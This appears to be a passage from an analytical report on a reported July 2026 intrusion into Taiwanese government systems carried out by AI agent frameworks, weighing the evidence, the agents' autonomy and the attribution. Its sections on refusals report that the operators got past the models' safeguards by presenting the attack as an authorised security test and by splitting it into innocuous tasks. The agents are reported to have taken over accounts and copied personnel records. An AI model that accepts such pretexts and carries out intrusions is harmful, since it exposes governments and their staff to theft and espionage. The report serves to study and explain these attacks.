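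Comments from outside experts can also be mistaken for confirmation. Liu quotes Kenny Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center, describing the incident as the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. The article gives no indication that Huang had seen the files. In SecureWorld, Morey Haber of BeyondTrust was more careful and began his assessment of the agents' role with "If the reporting is accurate".

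### The ministry's July security report

MODA went further in its less noticed monthly security report for July. 數位發展部's *資通安全網路月報* (2026) states that hackers used open-source AI agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, to attack government websites. It adds that hackers broke into a cloud service and that data leaked as a result.

The press release mentioned neither Hermes Agent nor a leak. The monthly report therefore officially supports two more parts of Dream's account, the second framework and the theft of government data. It does not mention Dream or give the number of records, the agency that lost them or the dates.

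However, the methods in the monthly report do not closely match those Dream described, which were guessed passwords, unsigned tokens, leftover test functions and an open user database. The ministry lists SQL injection, path traversal (making a website return files from outside the folder it is meant to serve) and flaws that let a visitor download any file. SecureWorld's account of Dream's report mentions only one SQL injection, which was a false alarm caused by an email server.

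The ministry may have been summarising several attacks. It treats the break-in at the cloud service separately from the flaws in individual websites, and Unit 42 had already described a different person running Hermes Agent, one of the frameworks used in the Taiwan operation, against other targets. It is also possible that the attackers did things in Taiwan that the recovered files do not record, or that officials sorted Dream's findings into broad categories. If the report covers several attacks, the leaked data may not be the personnel records.

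The monthly report's mention of Hermes Agent may not be independent of Dream. The report refers to a guide published on 31 July, so the ministry finished the report on or after that date. If the ministry finished it after 12 August, its staff could have taken the name from Dream's blog post. They could also have learned the name earlier, when Dream notified the affected bodies through the official emergency response teams.

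The incident counts in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' (數位發展部) monthly report do not help to check the figure of 85 accounts. Government bodies filed 145 incident reports in July, about 38% fewer than in July 2025, and 62 of the 145 came from exercises. One report can cover a single infected laptop or a break-in that affects dozens of accounts, so even a serious attack could add only a few reports.

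### The sixteen days before the first alert

The first alert went out sixteen days after the operation ended, but Taiwan may have noticed the attack sooner. If MODA's units noticed it on 1 July, they were quick, but the agents continued for three more days. If they noticed it on 19 July, the agents had finished more than two weeks earlier.

The ministry's wording slightly favours a later date. Its press release says the government "immediately" began to investigate and respond, and mentions this alongside the alerts that started on 20 July. If the investigation did begin as soon as the monitoring units found the attack, they probably found it shortly before the 20th. But the release may not be precise about timing, and officials may have spent some days working out what they were looking at before they warned anyone.

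On either reading, the alerts came too late to stop the operation Dream described, but they could still have helped other agencies search their records for the same activity or replace passwords before anyone used them again.

On 9 July, five days after the operation ended, a national cyber security committee discussed how to respond to threats from the most advanced AI models, according to meeting minutes from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部). This doesn't show that officials knew about the attack by then. Blanchard and Satter note that the threat of AI-assisted hacking had grown sharply over the previous few months, after leading laboratories released models such as Anthropic's Mythos, so the committee would probably have discussed the topic anyway.

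### Who noticed first

Liu reports that Dream "first discovered the attack", and Newtalk's summary of the Financial Times story also credits Dream. The Next Web describes a familiar pattern in which a private company spots an attack and the government later confirms it. MODA, however, credits its own monitoring units.

According to MODA's statement, the alerts began more than three weeks before Dream published anything, so the ministry cannot have learned of the attack from the blog post. Dream could still have known about the attack before the ministry did, because it notified the government bodies privately and has not said when. A warning before 20 July may have prompted the alerts, but by August MODA was probably already investigating.

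Both accounts may also be correct. MODA's units could have seen strange logins and requests in July without knowing what produced them, while Dream found the attackers' files elsewhere and worked backwards to the target. The ministry would then have detected the intrusion first, with Dream the first to understand how the system behind it worked. The date of Dream's notification and the text of the first alert would probably settle the matter. An alert on 20 July that described AI agents would be good evidence that the ministry knew the method by then, though it might have learned it from Dream.

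MODA's statement is stronger confirmation of Dream's account if the ministry identified OpenClaw from traces in its own systems, because two investigations would then have reached the same result independently. If the ministry first heard the name from Dream, the statement shows that officials found Dream's explanation believable after looking at their own networks, which is weaker but still useful evidence.

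### What Dream did not publish

Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck told TechRadar that Dream's report had several gaps. Dream published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other defenders recognise an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from. It also published no file hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the code.

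These omissions limit what outsiders can do with the report. With a list of internet addresses, another government could search its logs for visits from the same attackers. Finding any would also be independent evidence that the operation took place. A hash of the archive would reveal nothing about its contents, but if Dream later gave the files to another laboratory, that laboratory could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered them since publication.

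File hashes would be less useful for catching the attackers than they are in many cases, because Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are public programs whose files have the same hashes on legitimate users' computers. The scoring layer that the operators added would be more useful to search for, but they probably ran it on their own machines rather than the government's.

The archive contains officials' personnel records and possibly passwords that still work. That is a good reason for Dream not to release all of it, and would explain why Dream refused to share the data with Reuters. It is a weaker reason for withholding the attackers' addresses, or for not letting a trusted outside laboratory examine a copy with the personal data removed.

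Dream's researchers could not identify the AI model used in the attack. If a company hosted it, that company's records of the prompts would be a valuable check on the account, because they would come from neither Dream nor the Taiwanese government.

Hogue-Spears also noted that the report contained no confirmation from the victim. A day later, MODA confirmed only the general event.

### The contradiction over backdoors

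The most serious problem Hogue-Spears found is within Dream's report. Its executive summary claims that the attackers installed backdoors, which are hidden ways back into a system. But the detailed account says that a login requirement blocked the web shell, a small program that an intruder places on a web server to send it commands through a browser.

This has several possible explanations. The agents may have put the web shell on the server but been unable to use it because the server required a login to run the file, which would make "installed" true but misleading. They may have planted a different backdoor elsewhere. Or whoever wrote the summary may have relied on an early status report in which an agent claimed a success that later tests disproved.

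Exploring ChatGPT repeats the stronger version, stating that the system "established persistent access inside government systems", and SecureWorld's reference to "backdoor access" gives the same impression. Neither indicates that Dream's own detailed account suggests otherwise.

A working backdoor can let intruders return even after every user has changed their password, so the government would have to find and remove it. If there was no backdoor, the clean-up might only require replacing the stolen passwords and client secrets and fixing the original weaknesses. MODA has not mentioned backdoors. Until Dream corrects or explains the summary, the safest reading is that the agents tried to install a backdoor, but nobody has shown that they succeeded.

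The contradiction suggests that the report's detailed parts deserve more trust than its summary, where a company has the most to gain from a dramatic claim. It is not a good reason to reject the whole report. Dream argues on its website that traditional security tools "rely on manual processes", and an attack that ran largely by itself supports that sales argument much better than one carried out mostly by people. The company's commercial interest is therefore a reason to be cautious mainly about its claims of autonomy and novelty, and less about details such as the number of login groups the agents found.

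### Reasons to believe the account

The best evidence for Dream's account is that Taiwan's government then confirmed an attack of the same kind, in the same month, with one of the same two frameworks. MODA had finished its investigation by then and could have disputed Dream's account, but did not. However, governments often let inaccurate reports pass to avoid discussing the details.

Dream also took a risk by giving details that officials in Taiwan can check against their own systems, such as a login system with six realms, a developer guide on a particular documentation site and 84 successes out of 85. Dream sells to governments, so it could lose customers as well as its reputation if it made up an account of a government's network.

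The report also includes failures that an advertisement would probably have left out, such as the fruitless search of the sample code and the seven false alarms. The detailed account is also more credible because it mentions the blocked web shell, which weakens the claim in the summary.

These details help show that Dream had real files, but they are weaker evidence that everything the agents wrote in them is true. Dream could strengthen its case considerably by getting the affected ministry to confirm that the copied personnel records are genuine, even if the records are not published.

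### The main claims

| Claim | Who makes it | Who else confirms it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers attacked Taiwanese government agencies in July | MODA; the Financial Times, from an unnamed source | Dream describes an attack on an unnamed Asian government | An official link between MODA's case and Dream's |
| The attackers used AI agents | Dream and MODA | MODA names OpenClaw; the monthly report by 數位發展部 adds Hermes Agent | The model, and whether MODA identified the frameworks independently |
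| The operation ran from 1 to 4 July in twelve waves | Dream | Nobody | The date on which MODA's units noticed, and logs from the affected systems |
| The agents took over 85 accounts, and 84 opened internal systems | Dream | Nobody | MODA's own count |
| The agents copied at least 2,564 personnel records | Dream | 數位發展部 reports a data leak, possibly from another attack | A statement from the justice ministry |
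| The agents scanned the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies | Dream | Nobody | Statements or logs from those organisations |
| The attackers installed backdoors | Dream's summary | Nobody; Dream's detailed account says a login requirement blocked the web shell | A correction or explanation from Dream |
| The attack was near-autonomous | Dream | Nobody; MODA calls it a hybrid | A record of what the operators did |
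| The attackers have links to China | Outside experts | Neither Dream nor MODA | Evidence that identifies a person or group |
| The affected bodies have finished handling the attack | MODA | Nobody | A list of what they fixed and which passwords and secrets they replaced |

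## How much humans did and how much the agents did

Dream described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents, while the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) described a hybrid of the hackers' own work and help from AI agents. Some headlines went further than either, such as one in Tom's Hardware that called it the "first-ever end-to-end autonomous cyberattack" on Taiwan's government. But an intrusion involves many decisions, and people can make some while agents make others.

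| Decision | Who made it | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Probably people | The wording of the instruction that named the target |
| Setting the aim | People | How specific the aim was |
| Building the system | People | How many worked on it, for how long, and how much code AI wrote for them |
| Picking the path | Mostly agents | Whether the operators ever changed the ranking |
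| Carrying out the steps | Mostly agents | Whether hackers also worked by hand |
| Checking the results | Mostly agents | Who did the "manual confirmation" of some findings |
| Widening the targets | Agents, according to Tenable | Whether an operator asked for it |
| Using what the agents took | Unknown | Whether anyone has used it |

### Choosing the target and building the system

No published account quotes an instruction naming Taiwan as the target, so experts who say that people chose it are inferring this. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, says in SecureWorld that humans "appear to have selected the initial targets and objectives". Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, makes the same claim without the qualifier "appear" in a comment that Tenable quotes.

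They are probably right. The agents spent four days on one government and organisations connected with it, which suggests that someone had set the target. An agent with a free choice might have moved on to something easier. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from a security centre at the University of Texas (UT Austin RSOC, 2026), describes an agent that did so in another case. When it got stuck on one program, it surveyed ten families of software to find one with more installations to attack.

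How much the humans decided depends on how specific their instructions were. The operators made the most important choices themselves if they asked for personnel records from a particular ministry, but left those choices to the agents if they asked for anything valuable from the government. CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers* reports that the agents were "ordered" to keep looking for the most valuable targets. The scoring formula had no term for value, so the agents must have judged what was worth taking from an order like that or from the model's general knowledge.

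People also did skilled work before the attack. They joined two frameworks together and added the layer that ranked the agents' options, and Dream says such a system takes careful adjustment. Amir Becker, Dream's chief business and strategy officer, says in Lagonsin's article that an operation like this used to need a sophisticated team and months of work, whereas "this one ran for four days". That comparison is misleading because it counts preparation time only for the older operations. If two people spent three weeks building and testing the system, for example, they would have put in thirty working days before the agents sent their first request.

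However, the operators could reuse the system. To attack a second government, they would have to set a new goal and make some adjustments, but not build a new coordinating layer, so the human work required would fall with each attack.

### Getting past the model's refusals

SecureWorld reports that the models at first refused some of the steps, and that the operators got around this by calling the attack an authorised security test. If so, somebody probably read the refusals and changed the instructions. This may have happened during testing in June or during the attack itself, but the published accounts do not give a date.

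Tenable says the agents bypassed "their own AI safety guardrails", but it later quotes Surace, who says people persuaded the model. Both accounts could be partly right if an operator wrote the false claim once, in the system's standing instructions, and the coordinating program then passed it on to every sub-agent.

### Decisions during the four days

The best evidence that the agents made decisions is that the system followed its own scores when choosing a path. Lagonsin reports that the agents also changed tactics and checked their findings "without human direction at each step".

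Some of the other evidence of autonomy is weaker than it sounds. Tenable points out that the agents took over 85 accounts without a person testing each one by hand, but ordinary password-guessing programs have worked that way for decades and aren't considered autonomous. The decisions to try passwords based on staff numbers and then test the accounts on other systems are more interesting, though an operator could have suggested either one in a sentence.

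The only decision Dream is reported to have called "fully autonomous" was to follow the link to the developer documents. Its researchers presumably saw something in the files that ruled out a human request for that step. But following a link is a small decision, and it would be more useful to know whether Dream can also rule out a human request to use the 85 accounts on internal systems.

It is harder to tell who decided to widen the attack to the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies. Tenable says that the agents chose when to expand into new sectors, but it also treats the order of the targets, from the government portal to the nuclear agency to the energy companies, as matching China's known intelligence priorities. The order is weaker evidence of what the operators wanted if the agents picked the targets themselves. If it does reflect the operators' priorities, they probably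 influenced the choice, at least through a general instruction such as "look for critical infrastructure".

The published accounts end with the copying of the data. They do not describe anyone reading the personnel records, selling them or using the stolen passwords later. People presumably decided what to do with the data, since that depends on why somebody wanted it.

### Who launched the twelve waves

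The Taipei Times (2026) wrote that AI agents "launched 12 waves of attacks". Lagonsin also writes that the framework launched them, and CPO Magazine adds that lessons from each wave were used to plan the next "without human intervention". If that is right, the system could have run all 12 waves without a human operator.

However, none of these accounts describes what started the waves. A system can plan its next wave by itself and then wait for a person to approve the plan or type a command to begin. The pace does not rule this out, since twelve waves in four days is one every eight hours on average, which would have left a single operator enough time to read the results, start the next wave and sleep.

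Hermes Agent stops working towards a standing goal after a maximum number of turns. If the operators kept that limit, some waves may have ended because the agents ran out of turns. A person may then have restarted them, but the coordinating layer could equally have done so automatically.

Restarting an agent takes little skill, but the person who does it can also stop the attack, correct a mistake or add a new target. The Fortune article *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters". The operators in the Taiwan attack may have played a similar role or left the system alone.

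### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Much of the disagreement about this attack comes from the word "autonomous", which people use in at least three ways:

- **No human at any stage.** The system chooses its own victim and purpose, and no person builds it or starts it for the attack.
- **No human during the operation.** People build the system, give it a goal and start it, then leave it alone until it finishes.
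- **No human approving each step.** People may watch, restart the system or change its goal, but the agents don't wait for permission before each action.

For example, someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant table for six on Friday is involved from the start. If they then go for a walk and come back to a confirmed booking, no human was involved during the operation. A human was involved during it if they checked in halfway through and suggested a different part of town, even though the agent searched for tables and filled in the form without asking.

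The Taiwan attack clearly involved a human at some stage. Cris Thomas, a security researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter, "There's still a human in there somewhere." He argued that somebody had to choose the victim, set an objective and give the system its instructions, and that a capable operator was in charge. Surace made much the same argument and added that people had assembled the framework. He called the operation "near-autonomous rather than completely independent", and Tenable adopted his wording.

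Kenny Huang of the Taiwan Network Information Center called this the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. He told Liu that AI had moved beyond helping human hackers with parts of their work. He was comparing it with earlier attacks, in which a hacker might have asked a model to write code or look for a flaw, then decided what to do with the answer. Here, the system acted on the answers on its own and went on to the next step. That can be true even if, as Thomas says, people chose the target and built the system.

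Kelley's view fits both. She thinks people set the direction but could delegate much of the campaign to agents, which still allows for an operator who stepped in from time to time.

Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents "ran the intrusion end to end", a phrase that also depends on where the attack is said to begin. It reasonably describes the steps from the first web portal to the copying of the data. It would be wrong if it included somebody's decision to target Taiwan, and a reader who sees only the headline could easily think it does.

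These experts therefore disagree less than their quotes suggest. The news reports also do not indicate that any of them had studied the recovered files, so their comments are mostly arguments about how to describe Dream's account. Counting the experts on each side would therefore not help to test that account.

Dream's account is good evidence that no human approved each step. The headlines are accurate only if no human was involved during the operation, and the account is much weaker evidence for that, because a person who checked the results twice a day and typed a few words might have left little trace in the published details.

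Nobody has published a figure for how much of the work agents did in the Taiwan attack. For a 2025 campaign, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* reports Anthropic's estimate that agents did 80% to 90% of the work under human oversight. A percentage for Taiwan would not settle the question. Guessing passwords takes thousands of actions and choosing a country to attack takes one, so a count of actions would make the human part look trivial.

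### What MODA may have meant by a hybrid

MODA's description is harder to reconcile with a system that ran alone for four days. English reports translate its statement differently. Blanchard and Satter write that the hackers combined "manual operations" with AI-assisted attacks, while Liu quotes "conventional operations". Manual work means a person typing commands, whereas conventional work could include ordinary scanning programs that run for hours by themselves. The Chinese text refers to the hackers' own operations, which is closer to "manual" but does not rule out such programs.

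If MODA was describing the same operation as Dream, hackers probably worked alongside the agents during those four days. The recovered archive might not show this. A hacker who logged in to a government system from another computer would leave traces in the government's logs, but not necessarily in the agents' workspace. Dream could therefore have described the agents' work accurately but missed part of the attack.

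The ministry may instead have been summarising several attacks, which would explain why its July report lists methods missing from Dream's account. If people carried out some of the July attacks by hand and agents carried out others, "hybrid" would fairly describe the whole group, but we could infer very little from it about the operation that Dream reconstructed.

Another possibility is that MODA counted the hackers' preparation as the human share of the work. This seems less likely, because the ministry's investigators were looking at Taiwanese networks and would not normally see attackers building a system on their own computers. However, they could have learned about it from Dream.

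The mismatch in methods makes the explanation that there were several attacks slightly more likely than the others. MODA could easily settle this by saying whether it found manual activity in the systems that Dream named when notifying the affected bodies.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Dream probably already has some of the evidence, because files normally carry the time at which a program created or last changed them. If each wave began within seconds of the last one ending, at all hours, a program almost certainly started them. Irregular gaps that were longest at night in the operators' time zone would suggest that a person did. Neither pattern would be conclusive, since the system could have been waiting for a usage limit to reset. But Dream could publish the start and end times of all twelve waves without revealing anything about the victims.

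Messages from the operators would be better evidence. In the case UT Austin RSOC describes, researchers recovered a full session log containing a single human prompt. After that prompt, the agent listed targets, assessed their weaknesses and launched attacks. A similar log from the Taiwan attack would nearly prove that nobody intervened, provided it covered all four days and every sub-agent.

The wording of the instructions would also help show how much the agents decided for themselves. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis on a different attacker, found that the operator had told a group of twelve agents not to bother him or her. The agents then passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it to be outside their task, though the operator might well have wanted it. A similar mismatch in the Taiwan files, where the agents did something their instructions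 did not call for, would be good evidence that they were making their own choices.

The archive contains notes in Simplified Chinese, but it is unclear who wrote them. Tenable calls them operator communications, while SecureWorld calls them internal status reports, which agents also write. If people wrote them to each other about the results as they came in, somebody was at least watching the attack, but if agents wrote them for the coordinating program, they are not evidence that anyone was.

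The best test would be to compare Dream's files with the Taiwanese government's logs. Investigators could try to match each request that reached a government system with a record of an agent sending it. Unmatched requests from the attackers would suggest that a person sent them manually or that files are missing from the archive. Even if nearly every request matched, a person might have prompted the agents along the way, and the government's logs would not show that.

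## The evidence on who was behind it

The Simplified Chinese notes are also the main reason experts suspect a link to China. Much of the coverage does not separate the operators' language from their location or from whether a state directed them. The recovered files are fairly good evidence of the operators' language, but much weaker evidence of their location or of any state's involvement. People outside China also write in Simplified Chinese, and operators in China would not necessarily be working for the government.

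CPO Magazine took the Chinese text as a sign that someone "in the country" had deployed and managed the agents, but the text alone does not establish that. The experts in Liu's report were more careful, saying it was highly probable that the instigator had a link to China, "whether public or private".

Security analysts often describe attackers without identifying the group responsible. *CL-UNK-1068*, an analysis by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, covers a series of intrusions across Asia that began in 2020. It describes the attackers as native Chinese speakers who are probably spies, but doesn't match them to any known group.

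### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Dream found both Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters in the archive. According to Tenable, the operators' internal communications were in Simplified Chinese and the stolen government data was in Traditional Chinese. Mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia use Simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional ones.

Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck argues in TechRadar that Dream based its view of the attackers on this switch between scripts, but that only the Simplified Chinese is evidence about them. "Traditional Chinese in the stolen files is just Taiwan," he says. If Brazilian hackers had stolen the same records, their files would also have contained Traditional Chinese. He accepts that the notes and the choice of targets support the conclusion that the operator uses mainland Chinese, but says they do not identify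 a group or establish that a state was in charge.

His criticism is correct if Tenable's description of the files is correct. But Hogue-Spears took his description from Chinese-language coverage of Dream's report, and SecureWorld gives a different one, in which the Traditional Chinese appears in "target-facing analysis". That would mean the attackers or their agents wrote some of the Traditional Chinese. It would still be weak evidence of where the attackers came from, because language models tend to follow the language of the text they are working on, so an agent that had just read a page of Traditional Chinese might well have analysed it in the same language.

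It is also unclear whether people or agents wrote the Simplified Chinese notes. Notes between operators would be good evidence of their working language, because people rarely write to colleagues in a language they find difficult. Status reports from agents would be less direct evidence. The agents' instructions were probably in Simplified Chinese, but a model trained mainly on Chinese text might have used it even if its instructions were in another language. Nobody has identified the model, so that remains possible.

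Vocabulary would be a better clue than script. A program can convert Simplified characters to Traditional ones, but the two sides of the Taiwan Strait also use different words. "Software" is 软件 on the mainland and 軟體 in Taiwan, and a simple conversion of the mainland word gives 軟件, which looks out of place to a Taiwanese reader. Tenable, SecureWorld and Paganini mention only the scripts. Dream could strengthen its case by publishing a short list of words that indicate where the writer is from, without exposing anything about the victims.

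### Where the operators were

MODA's finding of an "overseas source" is the only official evidence of where the attack came from. Attackers often rent servers in other countries, so a foreign address may belong only to the last computer the attack passed through. MODA has not said whether it located the attackers or only the machines they used.

Analysts sometimes estimate attackers' location from the hours they work, but this would be of limited use here even if Dream published the times. Mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Western Australia share a time zone, so activity during office hours there would make Europe or America less likely but could not distinguish Beijing from Taipei. Agents can also work all night, so their activity may not match their operators' working hours.

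Unit 42 learned more about the other Chinese-speaking user of Hermes Agent. It judged with moderate confidence that he worked from Zhuhai, a city in southern China. According to Tenable, his exposed workspace contained session logs, lists of targets and login details for online services, which can lead to a payment, an email address or a name. None of the reports on the Taiwan archive mentions a similar lead. Dream did not identify the model, which suggests that the archive had no obvious key to an account with a company that hosts models.

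### The choice of targets

Tenable and Hogue-Spears think the targets match what Chinese intelligence services are known to want. The justice ministry is a plausible target for those services because it oversees Taiwan's prosecutors and the bureau that investigates espionage. A foreign service could use the ministry's personnel records to pick out people to watch or recruit. But the published accounts do not specify which employees the 2,564 records cover, and such records have other uses. For example, a fraudster could use them to impersonate an official, or a nationalist could use them to embarrass Taiwan's government.

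The targets are little help in choosing between suspects inside China, because a government hacker, a hired company and a nationalist volunteer would all have reason to attack a Taiwanese ministry. They are somewhat better evidence against an ordinary criminal, who could have found easier ways to make money. None of the accounts mentions a ransom demand, whereas the attacker that Tenable tracks as JADEPUFFER used an AI agent to extort money from a database's owner. The absence of a demand fits a spy, but it also fits a thief who planned to sell the Taiwanese records privately.

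### Tenable's three explanations

Tenable compared three explanations: a state-sponsored attack, an attack by a "state-adjacent contractor" or patriotic hacker, and a false flag, in which somebody else made the attack look Chinese. It considers the contractor or patriotic hacker most likely, with state sponsorship a close second.

Tenable's comparison of the Taiwan attack with two others helps explain that order. It found that the only unusual part of the three attacks was the use of AI agents. The attackers' servers, methods of entry and precautions against discovery were at "commodity levels", meaning that other attackers could easily get or copy them. One of the three attackers was the man in Zhuhai, who had built comparable tools alone. If one person can do that, the Taiwan operation did not need the resources of an intelligence service. The exposed archive also looks more like a small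 group's mistake than a careful state agency's, although state hackers make mistakes too.

China's use of private companies makes it plausible that a contractor carried out the attack. *Tall Tales*, a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a campaign of deceptive emails whose targets matched the Chinese government's interests. Citizen Lab thought the hackers probably only broke into email accounts, perhaps under a contract that left surveillance and harassment to others. The Taiwan operation could have worked similarly, with a company copying the data and a government agency using it.

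None of this is strong evidence against direct state involvement. A state agency can download free software as easily as anyone else, and has an extra reason to do so if it wants to hide its identity. Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group interpreted the use of free software differently. He told CPO Magazine that the operators had used public frameworks instead of a state's custom tools, then warned that the capability "won't stay in state hands", which implies that a state already had it. Dream's remarks about the skill needed to build the system don't help much in telling an agency from a contractor, since both hire skilled people.

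Tenable's leading explanation also covers both contractors and patriotic hackers, but only a contractor acting on an official's orders would be working for the state. Tenable's three categories have no obvious place for a Chinese-speaking criminal with no political motive. The table separates these possibilities and gives examples of evidence that would favour each.

| Explanation | Did a state direct it? | Evidence that would favour it |
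|---|---|---|
| Government hackers | Yes | Servers or private code that a known state group has also used |
| Contractor | Yes, if an official ordered the attack; no, if the company planned to find a buyer later | Messages or invoices to an official customer |
| Patriotic hacker | No | Political messages between the operators, or boasts online |
| Criminal | No | A ransom demand, or the records on sale |
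| False flag | Unknown | Signs that the operators normally worked in another language |

AI makes a false flag easier because a forger no longer has to write convincing notes in Chinese and can instead tell the agents to write every report in Simplified characters. But the forger would still have needed a reason to steal from Taiwan's government, and would have had to rely on someone finding the archive. A false flag is therefore less likely than the other explanations, though the language evidence alone cannot rule it out.

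All of these assessments rely on Dream's files. Tenable points out that no second security company has confirmed a link to a particular Chinese state body. The number of headlines about "China-linked" hackers therefore doesn't show how strong the evidence is. TechRadar writes in its summary that "China launched" the attack, but reports in the article itself that Dream did not tie the attack to any group.

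### Why Dream named no group

Dream cites company policy for not naming the government that the hackers attacked, but it evidently has no such rule about naming attackers. Axios' *Chinese phishers impersonate U.S. policy briefings* (2026) reported in February that Dream had attributed a spying campaign to Mustang Panda, a group linked to China. Those hackers had sent files disguised as American diplomatic summaries. In the Taiwan case, Lagonsin reports that Dream identified a Chinese-language operator but no state or named group. Dream probably lacked the evidence to go further.

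The two cases differ most in the software. *PlugX Diplomacy*, Dream's post on the earlier campaign, describes Mustang Panda's long use of PlugX, a family of malicious programs. Versions of PlugX differ in how they start, how they encrypt data and which commands they accept. One of them, DOPLUGS, has a reduced set of commands and its own encryption routines. Investigators who find the same unusual routine in two attacks have good reason to suspect a connection, because programmers working separately are unlikely to write it the same way.

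Hermes Agent and OpenClaw provide no such connection. *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) describes a worldwide boom in the use of OpenClaw. A centre under China's Ministry of Public Security warned in March that many copies were open to attack from the internet. Finding OpenClaw in an attack is therefore almost no evidence of who was using it.

Attackers with no connection to each other can also behave alike because they use the same tools. Tenable found "strikingly similar capability levels" in the Taiwan operator, the man in Zhuhai and JADEPUFFER, although it knew of no connection between them. It attributes the similarity to the free tools, which lead their users to work in much the same way. The design of the Taiwan system, with a coordinator and several sub-agents, is not distinctive either. 商傳媒's *AI自主攻擊入侵美聯邦機構 CISA發布指引急防「機器速度」威脅* (2026),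 a Taiwanese news report, describes an attack detected by Italy's cyber security agency in which one agent coordinated five others. An analyst who grouped attacks by design might wrongly link these two.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes users of such tools ranging from state services to lone individuals, in a growing number of countries. It adds that public attack frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same structure.

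AI can also cause the opposite error and make one group look like several. Lawfare, a website on national security, describes a group called SilkParasite that has used AI to speed up its programming and now produces more families of malicious software, which makes its attacks harder to link to each other. The security company Bitdefender published traces that can help others recognise SilkParasite's programs. Lawfare expects the group to recover quickly, though such exposure would once have set it back significantly.

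The best remaining clue may be the scoring layer, which the operators added themselves. Finding the same code in another attacker's files would link the two operations much more convincingly than Hermes Agent could. The link would be weaker if the operators had sold or shared the code. They could also have an AI model rewrite it before the next attack, which would leave investigators with little to match.

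### The official silence on attribution

According to Wang and LaMattina in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Tools To Target Taiwan*, MODA at first cited confidentiality. It later announced that it had investigated the source of the attacks, but did not explain why it named no country.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau regularly publishes figures on Chinese cyberattacks, so the government is not generally reluctant to accuse China. MODA may have traced the attack to foreign servers without learning who controlled them. It may also know more and be protecting its methods, or leaving any accusation to the security services. Its wording is consistent with all of these explanations, so the lack of an accusation is not evidence that China was uninvolved.

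No public attribution followed in the next week or so. CPO Magazine reported that there had been no formal attribution, and on 21 August the Taipei Times still described the campaign only as "believed to be linked to China". 商傳媒's report of 2 December covers American guidance on AI-agent attacks and intrusions in several countries, but it does not mention the Taiwan operation. A later finding by Taiwan or the United States on who was responsible would matter for diplomacy and also for others, such as victims whose insurance excludes attacks by states.

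Beijing did not answer the accusation when the story broke. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately reply to Blanchard and Satter. Liu also asked China's foreign ministry and internet regulator for comment.

However, China's government had dismissed Taiwan's earlier hacking accusations. *Taiwan Affairs Office*, a translation by Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University, covers a press conference on 21 January, more than five months before the attack. A reporter asked about Taiwan's claim that China had hacked its critical infrastructure throughout 2025. Peng Qing'en, the office's spokesman, accused Taiwan's governing party of "fabricating rumors" to distract from its own failings. He also accused Taiwan's military intelligence agencies of directing attacks on the mainland. The figure of nearly 4,000 incidents appears both in the translation and in Li (2026),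 *Around 4,000 cyberattack incidents originating from Taiwan investigated in 2025*, an article in the state-owned China Daily. Peng said this was 25% more than in 2024 and that the main targets included transport, finance, technology and energy.

A similar denial of the July attack would have been weak evidence, because Beijing would probably deny the attack whether it had ordered it, a contractor had acted without orders, or China had nothing to do with it.

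## Earlier AI-run intrusions and the claim to be first

Many headlines called the Taiwan operation the first of its kind. Lagonsin, working from Dream's release, more cautiously describes it as "one of the first documented cases" of autonomous agents breaching a government on this scale. Paganini reports that Amir Becker of Dream, who had spent years running cyber operations for Israeli military intelligence's Unit 8200, said he had never seen this level of autonomy directed at a government.

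Other attackers had already used AI agents to do much of the work of breaking in. Investigators learned about the main cases from different kinds of records, each incomplete.

| Record | Example | What it shows well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model company's logs | The 2025 campaign that used Claude | What the operators asked for, what the model produced, and when | Manual work, and work with another company's model |
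| Leaked conversations | The Mexican breaches | The operators' instructions and corrections | Work outside the saved conversations |
| A defender's monitoring | JADEPUFFER | The commands that reached a computer, timed to the second | The operators' instructions |
| The agents' working files | Taiwan | The agents' plans, reports and stolen data | What people did beforehand or on other computers |

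A case can therefore look more autonomous simply because of how investigators learned about it. The Mexican conversations include messages written by people, so anyone who reads them can see human involvement. A defender who sees only the commands arriving will rarely find evidence of that involvement, even if someone is instructing the agent all day.

### The 2025 campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.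 It says the agents got into high-value targets, including government agencies, but does not name the agencies or say how many there were.

The attackers built a framework that divided the work among several Claude sub-agents and connected them to ordinary open-source hacking tools. After an operator entered a target, the sub-agents mapped its systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the copied data by its value to an intelligence service. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests, much the same excuse as in the Taiwan attack. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

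Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with perhaps four to six important human decisions in each hacking campaign. People approved the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords inside a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the systems behind it. The operator spent two to ten minutes, about 1% to 14% of the total time, reviewing the findings and approving the attack, which could not have gone ahead without that approval.

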